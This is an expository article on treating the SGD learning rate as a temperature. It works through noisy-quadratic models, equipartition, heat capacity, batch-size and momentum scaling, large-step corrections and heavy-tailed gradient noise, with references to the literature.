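# The learning rate as a temperature in stochastic gradient descent

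## Stochastic gradient descent, its noise, and the physics terms used

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants train nearly all neural networks. SGD adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, in many small steps, and it estimates the direction of each step from a small random sample of training examples. If the scale of the steps stays fixed, the weights usually keep jittering around their best values without settling, and larger steps widen the jitter. A pollen grain in water also jitters, and it jitters more in warmer water. Since at least 1991, researchers have used this similarity to treat the learning rate, the setting that scales the steps, as a kind of temperature.

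### Why the weights keep moving

The loss L measures how badly a model does on its training data. It is an average of one error per example, and it depends on all the weights θ at once. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each weight, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. On a large data set the exact gradient costs too much to compute at every step. SGD instead draws a mini-batch of B examples at random, takes the average gradient g over those examples alone, and updates the weights by

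θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(θ(t)),

where η is the learning rate. The mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but any single draw misses it by some random amount. The variance of that miss, along one direction in the space of weights, is the gradient noise σ_g². It shrinks roughly as 1/B, because the peculiarities of individual examples partly cancel in a larger batch.

Near a minimum, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. At distance x from the minimum along one direction, the loss is higher by about ½ax², where the curvature a is the sharpness of that direction. With many weights, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which the bowl separates into independent parabolas, and its eigenvalues are their sharpnesses. The loss rises more steeply in directions with larger eigenvalues and is almost flat where the eigenvalue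 is near zero.

A model with a single weight x and two training examples shows why the motion persists. Let the first example's error be ½(x − 1)² and the second's ½(x + 1)². Their average is lowest at x = 0, where the full gradient is zero and the sharpness is 1. A mini-batch of one example has gradient x − 1 or x + 1, so the update is not zero even at the minimum. With η = 0.1, the weight jumps from 0 to +0.1 or −0.1. Each later step pulls the weight back by a tenth of its distance from 0 and adds or subtracts 0.1 at random. Because the pull grows with distance while the random change stays the same size, the weight keeps moving around the minimum without escaping.

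In the long run the positions it visits follow a fixed pattern, the stationary distribution, whose standard deviation is the spread σ. Here σ is 0.23, and it falls to 0.07 if η drops to 0.01. The wandering has a price, the thermal loss, which is the average loss above the minimum: about 0.026 at the larger learning rate and 0.0025 at the smaller. (All of this depends on the two examples having different minima. If a model can fit every example exactly, the individual gradients all vanish at the same point and the weights can stop there.)

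### A bead on a spring in a warm fluid

The matching system in physics is a small bead on a spring, immersed in a warm fluid. Stretching the spring by x stores energy E = ½kx², where k is its stiffness. The fluid's molecules strike the bead from all sides. Their combined drag slows it, and the unevenness of the blows pushes it about. After a while the probability of finding the bead at a given x stops changing and follows the Boltzmann distribution, also known as the Gibbs distribution:

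p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/T).

The temperature T is measured in units of energy here, so Boltzmann's constant is 1. High-energy positions are rare, but less rare in a warmer fluid.

For the spring, this formula gives a bell curve with variance T/k. The average energy is therefore ½k × T/k = T/2, which does not depend on the stiffness k. A stiffer spring keeps the bead closer to its rest position but stores the same energy on average. This is an example of the equipartition theorem, which states that in thermal equilibrium every term that enters the energy as a square holds T/2 on average. Heat capacity is the extra energy a system takes up per unit of extra temperature, so N springs have a heat capacity of N/2, counting only the energy of stretching.

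Free energy explains why the bead does not stay at the bottom. The free energy is F = U − TS, where U is the average energy and S is the entropy, which is minus the average of log p and grows as the distribution widens. At a fixed temperature and volume, equilibrium minimises F rather than U alone. A bell curve of variance v has U = kv/2 and an entropy of ½ log v plus a constant, so F is smallest at the Boltzmann variance, v = T/k. At T = 0 the entropy term disappears and the bead rests at the minimum.

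A process is quasi-static if it runs so slowly that the system stays close to equilibrium throughout. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a piston that slowly changes the volume of a chamber of gas. The molecules move fast and reach each new equilibrium long before the piston has gone much further. If the piston moved too quickly, the gas would not have time to stay close to equilibrium.

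Detailed balance means that every movement is as likely as its reverse. This is a stricter condition than a distribution that has stopped changing. Cars on a busy roundabout can have a constant density everywhere while all circulating the same way, but detailed balance rules out such currents. Thermal equilibrium satisfies detailed balance, while SGD often does not. Huang and Deng (2026), in their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, attribute this to gradient noise that differs between directions and from place to place. Probability can then keep circulating among the weights after the loss has levelled off. The distribution would take the simple form exp(−L/T) only if the noise were equal in all directions and at all points.

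### What corresponds to what

| In training | In physics |
|---|---|
| Loss L | Energy E |
| Learning rate η, through T = ησ_g²/2 | Temperature T |
| Spread σ of the weights around the minimum | Thermal motion |
| Sharpness a | Spring stiffness k |
| Thermal loss | Thermal energy, T/2 for each quadratic term |
| Slope of thermal loss against η | Heat capacity |

The formula for T comes from equating the rates at which noise adds variance to the weights and to the position of a bead in a thick fluid. Training time is measured as η times the number of steps, so that the slope pulls the weights back equally fast whatever η is. One unit of this time takes 1/η steps, and each step adds noise of variance η²σ_g², for a total of ησ_g². In units where the drag coefficient is 1, noise adds 2T to the variance of the bead's position per unit of time, so T = ησ_g²/2. In the two-example model σ_g² is 1,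 so T is 0.05 at the larger learning rate and the predicted thermal loss T/2 is 0.025, close to the true 0.026.

Authors use "temperature" for several different quantities. Liu and colleagues drop the constants and call η itself the temperature, and they call the slope of thermal loss against η the heat capacity. Huang and Deng use the ratio η/B, but warn that momentum (a running average of past gradients that many optimisers add) changes the factor and that the scaling fails for very large batches. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) estimate temperature from training runs. They take the average training loss as U and the entropy of the weights' distribution as S, estimate both at a range of learning rates, and obtain T as the change in U per unit change in S. This T need not be a multiple of η, which makes the idea easier to refute.

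### A temperature that also sets the clock

Raising the learning rate strengthens the noise and also moves the weights toward the minimum faster. Heating the bead's fluid without changing its drag strengthens the kicks, but a displaced bead still takes just as long to slide back. In the two-example model, the weight loses a tenth of its distance from the minimum per step at η = 0.1 and a hundredth at η = 0.01, so the approach takes about ten times as long at the lower rate. Liu and colleagues treat this as the central dilemma in choosing a learning rate, since a small η limits the noise and a large one brings the weights to the minimum sooner.

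Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, call the word "temperature" potentially "quite misleading" because η multiplies the drift as well as the diffusion. They trained a small two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, with 5% of the target tokens corrupted at random. After 1,000 steps they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold and tracked the fluctuation of the updates. The higher rate increased the fluctuation in a simple linear model, as the analogy predicts, but reduced it in the transformer. They attribute the difference to the linear model having only one minimum, so that a higher rate can only increase the fluctuation within it, whereas a transformer has many minima and flat directions, and larger steps drive it towards regions where the gradients fluctuate less. On that account, the analogy may still hold at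 any one place in the loss landscape, but it fails when changing η also moves the weights somewhere else.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) examines another role of temperature in physics, which is to help a system cross the barriers between stable states. It tests six training settings, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and finds that none acts as a temperature in this sense. A higher learning rate changed how fast events happened but gave no net help in crossing barriers, so the paper calls it "a clock, never a temperature". These results don't rule out a temperature that describes jitter within a single basin, but it would have to differ between states, because the paper also found SGD noise 2.5 times as strong in one of its two states as in the other.

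### From decreasing steps to thermodynamics

*A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), the founding paper of the subject, shows how to find the point at which an unknown function reaches a given value when only noisy readings are available, as in a bioassay where each trial yields a response or none. The method corrects the current guess after each reading by a step that shrinks over time, for instance as 1/n at the nth reading. If the step size is treated as a temperature, this amounts to cooling the system to absolute zero. Robbins and Monro proved that the mean squared distance from the target then goes to zero. The steps must add up to infinity, or the method might never reach the target from a bad first guess, and their squares must have a finite sum, or the noise would never die out.

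Interest in training with steps that do not shrink came with the neural networks of the late 1980s. Ritter and Schulten (1988) wrote down Fokker-Planck equations for a self-organising map, and Radons, Schuster and Werner (1990) did so for networks trained by backpropagation. These equations describe how a probability distribution drifts and spreads. Leen and Moody, in *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning* (1993), derived such an equation by expanding the exact update in powers of the learning rate and keeping the first two terms. They already recognised the main caveat, that the equilibrium is generally not a Boltzmann distribution in the loss, because the noise varies with position and, with more than one weight, the conditions for detailed balance usually fail.

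*Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) adds Gaussian noise to every update so that the weights sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the data. The variance of the added noise is proportional to the step size ε, while the variance from mini-batches is proportional to ε². As ε shrinks, the added noise dominates and the effective temperature approaches a constant, so the step size only sets how fast the sampling proceeds. Plain SGD has only the mini-batch noise, so its temperature falls with the step size.

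Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016), in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, asked whether plain SGD at a constant learning rate could sample from a posterior distribution without added noise. They modelled it as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the standard equation for a bead on a spring under heavy drag. They assumed that the noise was Gaussian and constant, that the steps were small enough to approximate continuous time, and that the loss was quadratic. Under these assumptions, the stationary covariance is proportional to η/B, and the predicted covariance closely matched the one they measured on linear and logistic regression. Over the next two years, several groups, including Smith and Le, Jastrzębski and colleagues, and Chaudhari and Soatto, applied the continuous-time description to deep networks. Chaudhari and Soatto also included a free energy in theirs.

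In *Fluctuation-Dissipation Relations for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), Yaida credits the temperature analogy to Léon Bottou's 1991 work but objects to the continuous-time mathematics used to describe SGD. Random kicks remain in a continuous-time limit only if they shrink as the square root of the time step. In SGD they shrink in proportion to the step itself, so a true limit contains no noise, and the continuous-time papers avoid this only by holding η finite in one place while sending it to zero in another. Yaida kept the steps discrete and derived relations that hold for any stationary distribution, whether or not the noise is Gaussian. For a quadratic loss, the first relation implies that the average loss exceeds the minimum by about η/4 times the total noise, which is again T/2 per direction. The objection is mathematically correct but matters only modestly in practice, since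 Yaida grants that the continuous equation is a reasonable approximation when the noise is Gaussian and η times the sharpness is far below 1.

In 2025, several papers borrowed thermodynamic concepts beyond temperature. Liu and colleagues matched equipartition, heat capacity and heat conduction to the training of language models, and used GPT-2 to test the prediction that loss varies linearly with learning rate. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues tested free-energy minimisation on image classifiers. In November, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues added pressure and volume in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025). In their analogy, pressure is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, and volume is half the squared length of the weight vector.

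## One noisy quadratic: spread, temperature and heat capacity

The temperature analogy is easiest to check on a single weight x with loss ½ax² and gradient noise of constant variance σ_g². Spread, temperature and thermal loss all have exact formulas here, and comparing them with their small-step limits shows which results hold only for small steps. The two-example model of the previous section is the case a = 1, σ_g = 1.

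### The spread

The full gradient of ½ax² is ax, and a mini-batch adds a random error ε with mean zero. One step of SGD therefore takes x to

x′ = x − η(ax + ε) = (1 − ηa)x − ηε.

The step shrinks the current position by the factor 1 − ηa and then adds a kick of −ηε. SGD draws each mini-batch afresh, so the kick is independent of the current position and the two variances add. Shrinking multiplies the old variance by (1 − ηa)², and the kick contributes η²σ_g². In the stationary distribution the variance is the same before and after the step:

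σ² = (1 − ηa)²σ² + η²σ_g².

Since 1 − (1 − ηa)² equals ηa(2 − ηa), the solution is

σ² = ησ_g² / (a(2 − ηa)).

(Readers who check this against Liu and colleagues will find the balance printed without the η² at one point in the main text and again in an appendix. Their final formula for σ is correct. Taken literally, the misprinted line would make the spread ten times too wide at η = 0.1, and wider still at smaller learning rates.)

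When ηa is far below 2, the denominator is close to 2a and the spread becomes

σ ≈ σ_g√(η/2a).

The spread thus grows as the square root of the learning rate, so halving the spread requires dividing the learning rate by four. In the two-example model, a tenfold cut in η narrowed the spread from 0.23 to 0.07, a factor of 3.2, close to √10.

This derivation uses only variances, so the noise need not be Gaussian, but the shape of the stationary distribution does depend on the noise. In the two-example model with η = 0.1, every kick is +0.1 or −0.1, and a weight that starts at the minimum always stays within 1 of it, whereas a Gaussian has infinite tails. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) works out the case of skewed noise, which skews the weights in the opposite direction. At ηa = 0.1 the formula gives the weights about 30% of the noise's skewness,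 and this share falls roughly as √(ηa). Each position is a weighted sum of past kicks, and with smaller steps more kicks contribute significantly to the sum, so the distribution is closer to a Gaussian.

### Why sharpness cancels

The thermal loss is the average of ½ax², or ½aσ². With the small-step spread it becomes

½a × ησ_g²/(2a) = ησ_g²/4.

With T = ησ_g²/2, the thermal loss is T/2 in every direction regardless of sharpness, just as equipartition gives springs of different stiffness the same average potential energy.

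The curvature a cancels because it scales both the loss that noise adds and the fraction of loss that the gradient removes. On average, each noise kick raises the loss by ½aη²σ_g², which is larger in sharper directions because the same displacement raises the loss more there. The gradient removes a fraction 2ηa of the existing thermal loss at every step. The two effects balance when the thermal loss is ησ_g²/4, whatever the value of a.

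With finite steps the cancellation is incomplete. The exact thermal loss is

(ησ_g²/4) / (1 − ηa/2),

and the table evaluates it for σ_g = 1 and η = 0.1, where the small-step limit is 0.025.

| Sharpness a | ηa | Spread σ | Thermal loss | 1/(ηa), in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.24 | 0.0250 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.0251 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.0263 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 1 |

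Over the first three rows, the sharpness rises a hundredfold but the thermal loss rises by only 5%. At a = 10, the thermal loss is twice its small-ηa limit. Here ηa = 1, so a step with the exact gradient would land on the minimum, and the whole spread of 0.1 comes from the gradient noise in the latest step. As ηa approaches 2, the thermal loss grows without bound.

There are two ways to describe this departure from equipartition. Itin gives each direction its own temperature, (ησ_g²/2)/(1 − ηa/2), so sharper directions are hotter even if the noise is the same everywhere. The other way is to keep the single temperature ησ_g²/2 and change the loss. For Gaussian noise, Itin shows that to first order in the step size the weights follow the Boltzmann distribution of a "shadow loss", which is the true loss minus η/4 times the squared gradient. On the quadratic, the shadow loss is a parabola of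 sharpness a(1 − ηa/2), and it reproduces the exact spread. At a = 10 and η = 0.1, the shadow loss has sharpness 5.

### Flat directions and the wait for equilibrium

At a = 0.01 the spread is about ten times as wide as at a = 1, but it adds the same amount to the loss. Liu and colleagues conclude that "flat directions are as evil as sharp directions", but this holds only once the weights have had time to spread out. A displaced weight takes about 1/(ηa) steps, the relaxation time, to return to 37% of its starting distance from the minimum, and the variance adjusts twice as fast. If a run starts exactly at the minimum, the thermal loss after t steps is a fraction 1 − (1 − ηa)^(2t) of its final value. With η = 0.1, a direction of sharpness 1 reaches 88% of that value in 10 steps. A direction of sharpness 0.01 reaches 18% after 100 steps and 86% after 1,000.

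At a = 0, nothing pulls the weight back. The update becomes x′ = x − ηε, a random walk whose variance grows by η²σ_g² at every step. With the numbers above, the spread is 10 after 10,000 steps and keeps growing, so there is no stationary distribution. The random walk does not raise the loss, because the loss does not depend on x.

The eventual thermal loss jumps from zero at a = 0 to 0.025 for every small positive a, but a finite run shows no such jump because the time to reach equilibrium grows as 1/a. In a run of 10,000 steps at η = 0.1, directions much flatter than a = 0.001 do not reach their full thermal loss of T/2, and in practice they behave like flat ones. Any count of directions based on equipartition therefore includes only those that had time to reach equilibrium, and a longer run at the same learning rate would include more of them.

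### Two heat capacities

Heat capacity is the slope of thermal loss against temperature, so its value depends on which quantity is used as the temperature. Liu and colleagues use the learning rate, which gives a slope of σ_g²/4 for each direction. The slope against T is always ½ per direction.

Suppose a = 1 and σ_g = 1. When η rises from 0.01 to 0.02, T rises from 0.005 to 0.01 and the thermal loss rises from about 0.0025 to 0.005, so the loss has a slope of 0.25 against η and 0.5 against T. A batch four times as large cuts σ_g² to a quarter, which lowers the slope against η to 0.0625 but leaves the slope against T at 0.5.

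The slope of the loss against T is the heat capacity, which depends only on the number of directions. It is N/2 for N directions, as it is for N springs. The slope against the learning rate η is easy to measure, but for SGD it is Nσ_g²/4, which also depends on the noise strength σ_g. Finding N from this slope therefore requires a separate measurement of σ_g, and an error of a factor of two in σ_g becomes a factor of four in N.

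Both values assume small steps. The exact slope against η is σ_g²/(2 − ηa)², which at ηa = 1 is four times the small-step value. With Itin's separate temperature for each direction, the ½ holds at any stable step size, but only because that temperature is defined as twice the thermal loss, so measuring ½ would not be a test of anything.

### Many weights at once

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) extend their 2016 analysis and set out the version for many weights. They keep the assumptions of constant Gaussian noise, small steps and a quadratic loss, and give reasons for them. The noise has covariance C/B, where B is the batch size and C is the covariance of single-example gradients. By the central limit theorem, the noise is nearly Gaussian when B is large, and C hardly changes while the weights stay in a small region. The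 weights can stay near a deep minimum for a very long time, because escape time typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. The assumptions often fail early in training, before the weights settle near a minimum. The quadratic must also have positive sharpness in every direction, so the analysis does not cover losses with flat directions.

Let A be the Hessian and Σ the covariance matrix of the weights, whose diagonal entries are the squared spreads. Under these assumptions, Σ satisfies

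ΣA + AΣ = (η/B)C.

Writing the single quadratic's variance balance with matrices gives the same result. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the discrete form as Σ = (I − ηA)Σ(I − ηA) + (η²/B)C, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying out and dividing by η leaves ΣA + AΣ − ηAΣA = (η/B)C, and the third term is negligible when the steps are small.

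They also repair the step to continuous time, to which Yaida objected. They grant that at a fixed batch size the path of the weights becomes deterministic as η shrinks, but they prove that the deviations from this path, magnified by √(B/η), converge to a random process. Near a minimum this is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, and multiplying its covariance by η/B to undo the magnification gives the solution of Mandt and colleagues' equation. The equation is therefore a sound leading-order approximation, even though its usual derivation is not rigorous.

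Along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the solution is

Σ_ij = (η/B) C_ij / (a_i + a_j).

For i = j, this is the small-step result for a single quadratic with gradient noise C_ii/B, so the spread in each direction doesn't depend on the other directions. For i ≠ j, correlated noise produces correlated weights. For example, if two directions have sharpnesses 1 and 0.1, unit gradient noise in each and a noise correlation of 0.5, then at η = 0.1 the weights have a correlation of 0.29.

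Each of these two directions still has a thermal loss of T/2, but the system is not in thermal equilibrium, so equal thermal losses are not enough to establish equilibrium. Itin proves that with Gaussian noise this kind of process satisfies detailed balance only if the Hessian and the noise covariance commute, which requires them to share a set of eigenvectors. Here the two matrices do not commute, so probability keeps circulating between the two weights.

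The total thermal loss across all directions is η/(4B) times the trace of C, where the trace is the gradient noise of a single example summed over directions. This total does not depend on the sharpnesses, even if the noise differs between directions, in which case each direction has its own temperature and share of the loss.

Mandt and colleagues fitted linear regressions to 4,898 wines with 11 features and to 45,730 protein structures with 8 features, and a logistic regression to 245,057 skin-colour samples with 3 features. They used batches of 100 for the linear regressions and 10,000 for the logistic regression. For one linear regression and the logistic regression, they compared the covariance of the weights that SGD visited with the prediction along two directions. For the wine data, they also compared it in all 11 dimensions. The measured and predicted covariances agreed very well.

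They mainly wanted to sample from the Bayesian posterior, which also tests whether one temperature is enough. For n training examples the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL), which is a Boltzmann distribution at T = 1/n. The best single learning rate they derive makes the average of T over all directions equal 1/n. They measured the remaining mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 18.7 for the wine data, 1,000.9 for the proteins and 0.471 for the skin samples. They then replaced η with a matrix that takes smaller steps where the gradients are noisier, so that every direction has a temperature of 1/n. The mismatch fell to 0.7, 1.8 and 0.005. Giving each weight its own learning rate left mismatches of 14.0, 678.4 and 0.921, because it ignores the correlations in the noise. So even in linear regression, one temperature describes the weights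 poorly with a single learning rate, but well once the matrix has evened out the temperatures.

Both kinds of regression in these tests have a single minimum, so the tests could not show the weights escaping from one minimum to another. Mandt and colleagues also set the learning rate by their formula instead of sweeping it, so the experiments test the shape of Σ more thoroughly than its growth with η.

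### Batch size

Since σ_g² is proportional to 1/B, T is proportional to η/B. Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) and Smith and Le (2018) applied this ratio to deep networks, where it is still commonly interpreted as the temperature. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, define temperature as η/B and use it to explain the linear scaling rule, in which practitioners multiply the learning rate and the batch size by the same factor. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), however, limits the η/B temperature to special cases, such as noise that is roughly equal in all directions.

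Multiplying both η and B by k also preserves the pace of training per example, since the weights take 1/k as many steps and each is k times as long. But it multiplies ηa by k too, which breaks the rule. In the two-example model, η = 0.1 with B = 1 and η = 1 with B = 10 both give T = 0.05, but the thermal loss is 0.026 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. At η = 2 and B = 20, T is still 0.05, but there is no longer a stationary distribution.

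A second correction matters when a batch holds a sizeable part of the data. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman show that if SGD draws B different examples from a fixed set of n, the noise variance is multiplied by an extra factor of 1 − B/n. A batch of half the data therefore has half the noise variance that the η/B rule predicts, and a full batch has none.

Park and colleagues' experiments cannot distinguish η/B from η. They trained one layer of a small network to imitate another network, with learning rates from 1/8 to 256, and found that the final loss rose sharply near η/B = 1 when the initial weights were small. The batch size was 4 throughout, so any other dependence on B would fit the results just as well.

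### Momentum

Heavy-ball momentum, also called Polyak momentum, gives the weights a velocity v:

v′ = βv − ηg, x′ = x + v′,

with β between 0 and 1. A single gradient g moves the weight by ηg at once, by βηg at the next step, by β²ηg after that, and so on. The total is ηg/(1 − β). Over long times, momentum therefore acts like plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − β), and the temperature is proportional to η/(B(1 − β)). Mandt and colleagues derive the same factor for many weights and find that momentum changes only the scale of Σ, leaving its shape alone. With a = 1, σ_g = 1 and η = 0.1, setting β to 0.9 raises the thermal loss from 0.026 to 0.257. Cutting η to 0.01 brings it back to 0.025.

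The velocity also brings the analogy closer to mechanics. In Mandt and colleagues' equations, the average kinetic energy equals the average thermal loss if each weight has a mass of 1/η, just as the average energy of a bead on a spring is split equally between motion and stretching.

Another common form of momentum keeps a running average of the gradients, m′ = βm + (1 − β)g, and updates x′ = x − ηm′. Each gradient then contributes ηg in total, so the factor 1/(1 − β) disappears and T is ησ_g²/2 again, as Itin points out. Averaging makes each kick smaller but also aligns successive kicks, and the two effects cancel in the small-step limit. At β = 0.9 and the same η, the two forms of momentum give temperatures that differ by a factor of ten.

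Momentum also shortens the relaxation time in flat directions and can lengthen it in sharp ones. *Momentum in large-batch training* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a flat direction relaxes as if the learning rate were η/(1 − β). Once ηa exceeds (1 − √β)², which is 0.0026 for β = 0.9, the weight oscillates across the minimum, and the oscillations shrink by a factor of √β per step regardless of sharpness. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.1, heavy-ball momentum reduces the relaxation time at a = 0.01 from 1,000 steps to about 90, but increases it at a = 1 from about 10 steps to 19.

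Wang and colleagues also study the scaling rule in a form of linear regression with infinitely many directions, where the sharpness falls off as a power law and the noise follows the sharpness. The loss levels off at a floor proportional to η/B for plain SGD and to η/(B(1 − β)) for heavy-ball momentum, as in the single quadratic. Stability limits η in plain SGD, so beyond some batch size η can no longer grow in proportion to B and the temperature has to fall. With momentum, raising β can hold the temperature steady, which extends the scaling rule to much larger batches.

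The rule fails for Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient at the point where the current velocity would carry the weights. Wang and colleagues show that, on a quadratic, this is the same as heavy-ball momentum with β reduced to β(1 − ηa). Sharp directions therefore get less momentum and a lower temperature. With β = 0.9, η = 0.1 and σ_g = 1, the thermal loss is 0.248 at a = 0.01, close to the heavy-ball value. At a = 1 it is 0.135, about half the heavy-ball value, so Nesterov momentum violates equipartition at a step size where plain SGD satisfies it to within about 5%.

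## Large steps and noise that grows away from the minimum

On a quadratic loss, the simple formulas for spread and thermal loss assume small steps and gradient noise that is the same everywhere. Large steps overshoot the minimum, and real mini-batch noise usually grows with distance from it. Both effects widen the spread, and together they can make the variance infinite at learning rates far below the usual stability limit.

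### Steps that overshoot

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the exact covariance equation of the previous section,

ΣA + AΣ − ηAΣA = (η/B)C,

and used simulations to compare it with the small-step version.

The exact thermal loss of a single weight, (ησ_g²/4)/(1 − ηa/2), curves upward from the small-step line ησ_g²/4 as ηa grows. With a = 1 and σ_g = 1, the loss is 1.5 at η = 1.5 and 9.5 at η = 1.9, whereas the line gives 0.375 and 0.475. The loss curve is 16 times as steep at η = 1.5 as near zero, so a single heat capacity no longer describes the system.

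The loss diverges at ηa = 2 because of overshooting. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, which is negative once ηa exceeds 1, so the weight lands on the far side. At ηa = 1.9 it lands at 90% of its previous distance. The gradient shrinks the distance at the same rate as at ηa = 0.1, but for the same a the noise in each step is 19 times as large. At ηa = 2 the gradient no longer shrinks the distance at all, so nothing removes the variance that the noise adds.

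Liu, Ziyin and Ueda simulated this single weight in 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps. The exact formula matched the measured variance at all stable learning rates. The continuous-time formula was acceptable only for ηa below 1 and did not predict the divergence. With two weights of sharpness 1 and 0.1, large steps also changed the shape of the distribution. At η = 1.5, the exact variance is four times the small-step value in the sharp direction but only 8% above it in the flat direction.

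They then ran linear regressions on 1,000 data points with batches of 100. The exact equation was again much more accurate than the continuous-time one, though with two weights it slightly overestimated the variance. They attribute the overestimate to approximating C by the Hessian. Their approximation also omits the factor 1 − B/n, which would lower the noise by a tenth if no example appears twice in a batch.

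Heavy-ball momentum with coefficient β raises the stability limit from ηa = 2 to ηa = 2(1 + β). At ηa = 2.75, plain SGD diverges, but SGD with momentum is stable if β is above 0.375. In a simulation at this ηa, a weight with momentum diverged as β fell towards 0.375, as the formula predicts.

Large steps also affect escape from a minimum. If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, multiplying the loss by a constant r raises the barrier and the temperature together. The continuous-time theory therefore predicts that the escape rate, relative to the curvature at the top of the barrier, stays the same. In the simulations of Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, this relative rate rose with r because a steeper loss also brings ηa closer to 2. Their formula reproduced the rise only after they multiplied it by a fitted constant.

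### A regression whose noise depends on the weight

Constant noise is unrealistic even for the simplest regression. Suppose that each example has one input u, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a label y = w*u + e, where w* is the best weight and the label noise e has mean zero and variance s². The error on an example is ½(wu − y)². Writing x = w − w* for the distance from the minimum, the gradient on one example is u²x − ue, and SGD with a batch size of 1 takes x to

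x′ = (1 − ηu²)x + ηue.

The average of u² is 1, so the sharpness of the full loss is 1. The average of u⁴ is 3, which makes the variance of the gradient noise s² + 2x². Only the label noise contributes at the minimum. Farther away, the gradients also differ because examples with larger u have steeper parabolas.

The variance balance works as before, except that the average of (1 − ηu²)² is 1 − 2η + 3η²:

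σ² = (1 − 2η + 3η²)σ² + η²s², so σ² = ηs²/(2 − 3η).

This is the one-weight case of a theorem that *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves for any number of weights and any batch size. The variance is finite only for η below 2/3. The constant-noise formula, ηs²/(2 − η), fixes the noise at its value at the minimum and gives a finite variance for any η below 2.

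| η | σ²/s², small steps | σ²/s², constant noise | σ²/s², exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.429 | 3.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | infinite |

At η = 0.1, the constant-noise formula gives a variance about 11% too low, which would be hard to notice in an experiment. At η = 0.5, the true variance is three times the formula's prediction.

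The covariance equation of Liu, Ziyin and Ueda still holds if C is the noise averaged over the stationary distribution, here s² + 2σ². But a wider spread now raises the average noise, which widens the spread further. At η = 0.5 this feedback settles when the average noise reaches 3s², but it never settles if η is 2/3 or more. The physical counterpart is a bead in a fluid that gets warmer with distance from the bead's rest position, so the bead has no single temperature.

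With B examples per batch, the variance becomes

σ² = (η/B)s² / (2 − η − 2η/B),

and the limit on η rises to 2B/(B + 2), or 1.67 for batches of ten. The random inputs contribute the term 2η/B, which stays the same if η and B grow by the same factor. Only the overshooting term, η, breaks the linear scaling rule. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues also blame a term in 1/B² for the rule's failure at small batch sizes, but in their own theorem that term carries a factor of η², so scaling η and B together leaves it unchanged too.

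The limit is much stricter when there are more weights. Each example's error depends on the displacement in every direction, and its gradient moves the weights along the whole input vector, so displacement in one direction adds noise to all the others. For d independent standard normal inputs, *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020) proves that the variance is finite only for η below 2B/(d + B + 1). With 100 inputs and a batch size of 1, the limit is about 0.02, even though the sharpness is still 1 in every direction.

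### Heavy tails in the noise and in the weights

A distribution has a power-law tail if the chance of a value beyond t falls as t^(−α), where α is the tail index. Extreme values are more common when α is small, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. Either the gradient noise or the weights can have such heavy tails.

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda checked that the spread formula does not depend on Gaussian noise by repeating their one-weight simulation with noise from a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and from a skewed χ² distribution. Both distributions have finite variance, and the formula fitted as well as it did for Gaussian noise. If the noise had infinite variance, σ_g² would not exist, and neither would T = ησ_g²/2.

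In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) argued that neural networks have noise of this kind. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs). At regular intervals they computed the gradient noise of many mini-batches, pooled all the components, and compared the size of single values with that of sums. The sum of 100 independent Gaussian values is typically 10 times as large as one value, whereas at α = 1 it is 100 times as large. They estimated α at 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and at 1.0 to 1.1 for convolutional networks of sufficient size. Larger batches hardly changed the estimates. They argued that SGD therefore moves partly by jumps, and that the time it needs to leave a minimum depends on the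 width of the basin rather than the height of the barrier.

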